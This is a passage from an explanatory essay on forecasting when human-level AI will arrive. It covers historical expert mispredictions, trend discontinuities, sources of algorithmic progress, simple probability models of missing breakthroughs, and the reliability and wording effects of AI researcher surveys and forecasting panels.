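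Muehlhauser's example from mathematics is less encouraging, because David Hilbert could state three problems exactly and still got the order of their solutions backwards. In a lecture in the early 1920s, he said that probably everyone present would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental. That last proof came a few years later, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

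The ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily towards a known target, the human champion's rating. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no partial score. Forecasters of human-level AI have many scores to extrapolate, but as with time horizons, nobody knows which score would mean that AI had reached human level.

### Experts shortly before a breakthrough

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, on a walk through London, he realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could act on two more atoms, and the reaction would keep itself going. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell says the problem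 went from impossible to essentially solved within a day, and he tells the story as a warning to people who take comfort from experts' doubts about human-level AI.

The solution still took nine years to put into practice. Szilard did not know of an element that would behave as he needed. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Someone who heard Szilard's idea in 1933 would have known that one breakthrough had happened, but not that a second was necessary or that it would take five years.

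Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, gives similar examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he did it himself. Yudkowsky argues that an expert who thinks "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project know even less, because the date depends on what the best-informed researchers know, not on what the average researcher knows.

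The essay's title refers to how fire alarms work. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people who see smoke often wait to see how others react. When an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected no event to do this for AGI, because experts could dispute the meaning of every sign until the end.

He also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant based their dates on any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best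 result was then 50% to 60%, and within a few months a paper reported up to 70%.

One objection to the historical cases is that writers pick them for their drama and tend to leave out the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Yudkowsky accepts that many people said flight was decades away when it really was. Forecasters have also predicted breakthroughs too early, as Simon and Good did with AI. Fermi's case is weaker than it looks, because he gave the chain reaction a 10% chance rather than ruling it out.

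The cases do support the narrower conclusion that if experts are as likely to say "I can't see how" two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it, hearing them say it should not make anyone's estimate of its arrival earlier or later.

### How often technological trends jump

A fairer test would look at many technologies, including those without a good story. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) comes closer, although it measures jumps in performance rather than what experts expected. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

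AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

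| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | airspeed record | 19 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | errors in recognising images | under 10 years |
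| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | playing strength | none over 10 years |

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. Such jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend and contributed 14% of total progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts' summary of the same work, cautions that much of the data is somewhat unreliable and that the method required many judgement calls, though the researchers expect the broad picture to hold.

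Whether a breakthrough shows up as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were at first more cost-effective than earlier explosives. Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but deaths from syphilis in the United States show no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate when doctors began to use it.

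A breakthrough can also make a forecast wrong by changing the rate of later progress, even if it doesn't produce a large jump. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterwards. A forecaster who allowed for the aircraft's 19-year jump but kept the old rate would have predicted a record more than 1,100 miles per hour too low after another decade.

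### Where progress in AI came from

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, won over most AI researchers after AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image recognition contest. AlexNet's error rate was about ten percentage points lower than the previous winner's, compared with an improvement of two or three points the year before. That is roughly four years of progress in one, well below AI Impacts' threshold, although the trend is based on only two earlier years of the contest.

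The basic idea was already familiar. Good wrote about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, in 1959, and in 1961 Shannon imagined a computer that resembles a neural network, with large groups of components sharing each function. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues preferred other methods. These people foresaw the general approach but could not say when it would work, which is the reverse of the reply to Popper.

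The transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, mainly for translation, and nearly all leading language models now use it. It can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once, while the older long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads them one at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much the transformer and other innovations had contributed to training efficiency. They started from an earlier estimate that, because of better algorithms, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute required in 2012 to train a language model to the same performance.

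Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, while multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. When they extended these curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of a factor of 3,360.

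| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They also point out that an innovation whose advantage grows with scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment. This makes Popper's problem worse, since researchers may already have a breakthrough and not recognise it until someone tests it with enough compute.

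The results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A small error in the slope of the curves would change the final factors a lot. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test it. They combined model designs and collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained a small model on each combination. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found mattered most. Patel and Han also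 think the main value of later designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Together, the two studies suggest that there was one very large architectural change, followed by years in which people mostly improved the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data might explain most progress in software, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few innovations that work best at large scale.

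Estimates of the overall rate can hide these differences. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, and argues that each measures something different. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter. A series of ever-larger modern transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

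Reasoning models came next. In 2022 researchers had found that language models did much better on some problems when prompted to work step by step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the ability to add large numbers, for example, appeared suddenly this way while overall performance was improving steadily. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, went further by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for those that succeed. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the method began to work partly because ordinary training had made models good enough to earn some rewards. The timing therefore depended on a measurable trend, even if few people knew what it would make possible.

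It came as an older source of progress seemed to be failing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines in late 2024 announcing the end of scaling, and widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that for 18 months OpenAI improved its main models only through reinforcement learning and other work after initial training, without changing the underlying model. Anyone who had extrapolated from initial training alone would have expected a slowdown that did not happen.

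These breakthroughs can be compared roughly with the ordinary growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that training compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year, and that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more compute. At that rate, reasoning was worth about 20 months of growth. The transformer's advantage at 2017 scale, which they put at about 77 times, was worth about three years. Both are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump, although reasoning models cost more to run and training efficiency is only one measure of progress.

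None of the three breakthroughs therefore broke AI's trends the way nuclear weapons broke the trend in explosives. They seem to have helped keep the trends going. This supports using trends to forecast AI over a few years, but anyone who extends a trend is assuming that researchers will keep making such discoveries. If the next one is late, the trend will slow down without any warning in the past data.

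### A test of people and models

If the rate of discovery is predictable, forecasters should be able to date particular advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. For 100 of the results, all in AI, they gave people and the language model GPT-4o the same background information from before each result appeared.

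| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an advance will happen | 73% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Choose the method behind it from four options | 67% correct | 40% correct |
| Predict the month (maximum score 1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The date score falls by about 10% for each month of error. Missing every date by a little over four months would give a score of 0.65, and missing by six months would give about 0.54. People scored better than the model, but the model was old, and they took the test after the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any result they recognised, but that could not remove everything they had learned since the events.

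On the full set of questions, without the background information, all six models dated advances too late on average. Their median errors ranged from 4 to 26 months. Always guessing the average date would have scored higher than any of the models, but nobody could have done this in advance, because it requires knowing when the events happened.

The models' predictions look late partly because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model expected an advance in 2025 and it still has not happened, the test does not count that error. This selection skews the remaining errors towards "too late", just as selection skewed Armstrong and Sotala's collection of failed predictions towards "too early". The finding is a reason to distrust these models' dates, but it does not show that forecasters should make every date earlier.

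The test also bears on Popper's argument. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from a list of four 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did. Choosing from a list is much easier because somebody has already described the discovery.

### Hazard rates

When forecasters cannot name the missing discovery, they can still estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes 20 rolls on average. After 50 failures, the person rolling should still expect to need 20 more, and the same is true just before the roll that succeeds.

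If each roll stands for a year, the hazard rate is 5% a year. The chance of success is 23% within five years and 64% within twenty. Each year until success, a forecaster would correctly say "about twenty years". Repeated forecasts that human-level AI is twenty years away, the subject of an old joke, are therefore not proof of bad forecasting. The die also shows why a sound forecast can give no warning, since nothing changes in the year before success.

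Nobody knows how likely a breakthrough to human-level AI is in any given year. *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of AGI using only when research began, how much effort has gone into it and how often people have achieved comparably ambitious goals. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than hiring a human.

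Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such problems, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after n failures. This would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number that reflects how hard the goal seems at the start. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, the chance after n failed years is 1/(300 + n). There were 64 failed years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2020, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is then about 4%.

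Each failure lowers the hazard rate slightly because it is evidence that the problem is hard. But a year of work by thousands of researchers should count for more than a year by a few dozen. When Davidson also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of compute, both of which had grown quickly, his central estimate rose to 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for people to adjust with evidence about AI itself. Since the method does not use information about what AI systems can do, it would have produced nearly the same estimate if language models had made no progress after 2021. It is now mainly of interest as an example of reasoning from very little information.

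### How many breakthroughs are missing

A forecaster who knows more about AI can estimate separately how many breakthroughs are missing and how quickly they arrive. Suppose they arrive at random, on average one every five years, and human-level AI follows as soon as the last one is in place. The chance of human-level AI within five years is then 100% if no breakthroughs are missing, 63% if one is missing, and only 8% if three are missing. Someone who thinks these three cases equally likely should put the chance at their average, 57%.

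The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of one event per period, the chance of no event is 1/e, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, the chance of exactly two is 18%, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The same method works for other rates.

| Average time between breakthroughs | None missing | One missing | Three missing | Equal weight on each |
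|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100% | 39% | 1% | 47% |
| 5 years | 100% | 63% | 8% | 57% |
| 2.5 years | 100% | 86% | 32% | 73% |

A fourfold change in the rate of breakthroughs moves the average chance only from 47% to 73%. At one breakthrough every five years, the chance ranges from 8% to 100%, depending on how many breakthroughs are missing. Uncertainty about the number missing therefore matters more than uncertainty about the rate, at least in these cases.

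Waiting gives the forecaster some information about how many breakthroughs were missing at the start. If five years pass without human-level AI, the forecaster can rule out zero. The chance that three were missing rises from 33% to 71%, because a long wait is more likely in that case. The hazard rate in Davidson's model falls over time for the same reason. But the forecaster would learn this only after five years, and might still not know how many of the three had already arrived.

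Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis listed several problems researchers still have to solve: continual learning (updating a model's knowledge from new experience), better memory over long tasks, reasoning without basic mistakes, and greater consistency. Yet he expected AGI within two or three years. If three of these problems needed separate breakthroughs, and one arrived every five years on average, the chance of solving all three in that time would be only about 1% or 2%. He must therefore expect breakthroughs to come much faster, or think that engineers can solve most of these problems with existing methods.

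LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, believes the gap is larger. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that making language models bigger would not be enough. He thinks an intelligent machine needs a model of the world that it learns largely by observation, as infants do, and can use to predict the results of its actions and plan. He proposed a design with separate parts for perception, prediction, memory and goals. Language models have since become better at planning long tasks, which weakens his argument as it applies to software work, though less clearly as it applies to machines that act in the physical world.

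Others think present methods may be enough. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency and argued that models mostly needed practical improvements such as better tools and longer memory. On this view, a weakness like poor memory is not evidence of a missing breakthrough. Reinforcement learning gives the view some support, because it was an old method that began to work on language models once they were good enough. But it is easy to describe a breakthrough as engineering in hindsight, and present methods have not yet produced undisputed human-level AI.

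Better evidence has not yet settled this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that after the next breakthrough, researchers would still not know how many more they needed. A forecaster can at least test the claims one at a time. If a developer greatly improves continual learning with more compute and data but no new idea, fewer breakthroughs were probably missing than LeCun thinks. If large investments in continual learning keep failing, more were probably missing than Aschenbrenner thinks.

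AI systems that do research could also change the rate. If the speedup of about 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates applied equally to breakthroughs, the average chance in the example would rise from 57% to 69%. Whether it would apply equally depends on the kind of work. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many versions and measuring the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration of such research but not prevent it.

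The discovery of a new architecture may be harder to speed up. If the architecture's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, researchers need large training runs to discover that advantage. A thousand automated researchers could propose ideas much faster than people do, but they would all have to test them on the same limited supply of compute.

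## What surveys and forecasting crowds say, and how stable their answers are

Nobody knows how many breakthroughs human-level AI still requires, so people who want a date for it often ask AI researchers. Researchers know the technology best, but they can still be bad at predicting it. Psychologists have studied when experience makes someone a good judge, and predicting when human-level AI will arrive is close to the worst case they describe.

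### When experience leads to good judgement

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied experts in different fields. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants generally perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform poorly despite years of experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors are good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

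Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded together that intuition is reliable only when a situation contains regular signs of what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses who care for newborns can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. A stock trader probably has no such signs to learn, since a stock's price already reflects what the public knows.

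AI researchers meet both conditions in much of their daily work. They repeatedly change a model and find out fairly soon whether the change helped. But none of them has seen human-level AI arrive, so none has learned from experience which signs come first. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar split among finance professionals and intelligence analysts, whose feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term questions makes them confident even on questions where they have little skill. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers.

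The two conditions apply to intuition, so a researcher who carefully models AI progress might do better. Few seem to have done this. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025), only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI smarter than humans would arrive, so most of the answers are probably quick impressions.

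### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more publication venues. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
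|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The response rate for AI Impacts' survey was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

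Each date in the table is the year by which respondents' average probability reached 50%, not the median of a list of years. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, then averaged the curves. The resulting distribution is very wide. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031, but did not reach 80% until 2110.

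A survey from 2012 and 2013 had already produced dates close to the latest ones. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They asked different people and used the looser definition, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Still, the headline date moved from the 2040s to 2061 and back to 2042.

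### Thirteen years earlier after fourteen months

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and well-known researchers signed public letters warning about the dangers of AI. These events are the obvious explanation, but a change in who answered the surveys could also have moved the date.

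Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the two original conferences, 58% of the 2023 sample, held opinions very similar to those of the whole group. Chance is also unlikely to explain the shift. Among people who answered the same version of the question, a difference that large would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys if opinion had not changed.

The same researchers' predictions for nearer events changed much less. Both surveys included questions about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in all three surveys, only three had earlier dates than in 2016, and most had later ones. If researchers had based their HLMI date on when they expected earlier steps to happen, a 13-year change in that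 date would probably have come with larger changes in the dates for those steps.

The shift also looks smaller as a change in probability. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, though the forecast's actual figure was probably somewhat higher because such curves usually rise fastest at first. In 2023 the chance by 2047 was 50%, so researchers had raised it by perhaps 15 percentage points, a substantial but unsurprising response to the events of that year. The median moved so far because the curve is nearly flat around it, so a small rise in probability shifts the 50% point by many years.

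### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely to have arrived. The other half see three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that the milestone arrives within each. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both versions.

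In 2023, respondents' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed depending on whether they gave years or probabilities. Those who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the answers before any curve-fitting, and the same gap appears in them.

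| Question in 2023 | Middle answer | Range of the middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until HLMI is 50% likely? | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| How many years until full automation is 50% likely? | 70 years | 20 to 200 years |
| How likely is full automation within 50 years? | 10% | 0% to 60% |

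The two versions of the question produced answers 17 years apart, while the field's combined forecast moved by 13 years after ChatGPT. The difference between versions does not explain that move, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years. Even the later of the two answers in 2023 was earlier than the combined answer in 2022. But the forecast of HLMI in 2047 reflects partly what researchers think and partly how AI Impacts mixed its questions.

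The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is much larger, at 69 years in 2023 and still 56 in the latest survey. As Grace and colleagues point out, occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, or nearly every one. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar opinions.

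Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they describe two differences between the questions. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about full automation had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

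That last step might have a strong effect. Kahneman and Klein describe experiments in which people estimate the average price of a German car after a question that mentions either $100,000 or $30,000. The larger figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, the smaller one makes them think of Volkswagens, and their estimates end up far apart. Similarly, someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general. The later date could be the better one, because full automation has to wait for the hardest job, or the respondent may have given one vivid example too much weight. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

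Adamczewski recommends combining the two targets into a single forecast. His version, which also uses the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the average, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He says he has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. His stronger argument is about how the survey is reported. Of the 20 publications he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of them gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both. People who see only the earlier date will think researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than the full set of answers suggests.

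The answers remain inconsistent even when combined. A median of 2073 is 26 years later than one of the original dates and 43 years earlier than the other. Adamczewski also found that respondents were split on full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so a date in the middle matches few respondents' views.

### Asking the same people again

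Each AI Impacts survey reaches a different group, so the totals don't show how far individuals changed their minds. To measure this, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote again in late 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies, 49 of which could be matched to usable answers from 2016. These 49 people were asked exactly the same question about HLMI both times.

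In a little over three years, the group's date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, and the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The change was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance in a group of 49, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. It is better evidence that they had not become much more optimistic, at a time when language models were already improving quickly.

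Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group about a less demanding target. They asked when machines would together be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This group gave a 50% chance by 2060, and reanalysing the 2016 answers with the same method gave 2058. The similarity of these dates in 2019 was weak evidence that expert opinion was stable or that the forecasts were reliable, because by 2023 the AI Impacts date had moved 13 years earlier.

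The 2019 survey also found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected to wait about half as long for human-level AI as those who took theirs in North America. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Where someone studied as an undergraduate seems unlikely to be evidence about the date, so at least one group is probably relying on something other than evidence about AI.

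### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly to try to improve on one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute also asks superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Regular questions that are resolved within months give panelists some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential, but only on short-term forecasts.

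The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, eight years later than the latest AI Impacts date for HLMI. Definitions don't explain this gap, since the panel's target is easier in most respects. It mostly leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The panel also answered about 16 months later than the survey, after a period of rapid progress, and its median would be later still without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

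Panels have weaknesses too. Todd, who joined this panel in August 2025, called his own forecasts "rushed". He found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts had, so forecasters with a good record on world politics may not be as good at forecasting AI.

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast, revise it at any time and receive a score when the question comes due. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median year for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, which cut the expected wait from 16 years to six. Sarma and colleagues describe a larger drop over a longer period, from about 50 years to five. The crowd can respond to news within hours, while AI Impacts takes more than a year to publish a survey, but the faster response is useful only if forecasters know how much each piece of news should change the date.

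Researchers' answers varied widely in a small poll from October 2026. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI when a system would handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, 19% expected one in three to five years, and about 4% thought it was impossible.

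Of the same respondents, 52% said that AGI would need a fundamental discovery, while 19% thought current methods were enough. Since 66% put AGI within five years or in the past, at least 18% must have given one of those dates and also said that a discovery was needed. Some of them may expect the discovery very soon. Anyone who said that AGI already exists and still needs a fundamental discovery was probably using two definitions of AGI.

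### Where forecasts stand

The table lists recent positions, starting with the earliest dates. Besides the sources above, it includes the probabilities that the writer Scott Alexander gave in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster | Event | When they answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll | AI that equals a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | 22% say it exists; 66% say it exists or will within five years |
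| AI Futures Project | superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | probably 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | AGI | autumn 2026 | 65% by 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | earlier in 2026 | 50% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | general AI | 2025 | 50% by 2031 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | undated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
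| AI Impacts | HLMI | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | full automation of labor | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |

Forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ, for example on whether physical jobs count. Alexander separates AI being able to do knowledge work from AI actually doing it. He gives only a 50% chance that, within ten years of AI becoming able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will be doing half of them. His median would therefore be well into the 2040s for an economist who cares about actual use.

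Portfolio notes that the latest AI Impacts answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate most of the recent improvement in agents and mathematics. The respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. The 2042 date is the newest from a large survey of researchers, but those researchers might give a different date today.

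### Who answers, and what they have to gain

The selection effects that probably made the old predictions look too optimistic may also affect surveys. Surveying everyone who wrote a conference paper removes most of the advantage that optimistic predictions have in getting published. But AI Impacts notes that optimistic people are also more likely to become AI experts.

The surveys may also lean the other way. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples. These researchers can see models that nobody else has used, so they may have better evidence. But they work among colleagues who mostly expect rapid progress, and many own shares that would be worth more if it came. Underrepresenting them makes the survey both less informed and less biased, and nobody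 can calculate the net effect on the date.

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey did not answer. If half of those who did answer expect HLMI by 2042, they make up 5% of everyone invited, so the share of the whole group who agree could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%. The true range is probably much narrower. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. It also checked whether people with unusual opinions were more likely to respond, and found no sign of this that would change the results much. Few respondents had thought hard about timing, which suggests that the sample was not mostly enthusiasts, but is also the reason to doubt that the answers reflect much thought.

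Incentives affect individual forecasters more strongly. The head of an AI company who predicts AGI in two years may attract investors, staff and government attention. Forecasters who work on AI safety may raise money more easily if the danger seems close. An academic risks ridicule by predicting AGI too early, as the founders of the field did, but loses little by saying "decades" like everyone else. A scientist whose career rests on an alternative to language models has a reason to expect language models to fail.

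A forecaster can have these incentives and still be right. Company leaders have the most obvious motive to exaggerate, but according to Todd's comparison, their short-term predictions have recently been only slightly too early. Forecasters on every side have motives, so a reader who discounts only the forecasts that seem self-serving will mostly be overlooking the incentives behind the others.

### What agreement, disagreement and drift show

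The best argument for a large survey is that errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average can be accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. With thousands of respondents, the average hardly depends on who happened to reply. But a shared bias does not cancel, however many people AI Impacts asks. The two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart, so at least one wording must shift many people's answers in the same direction by eight years or more.

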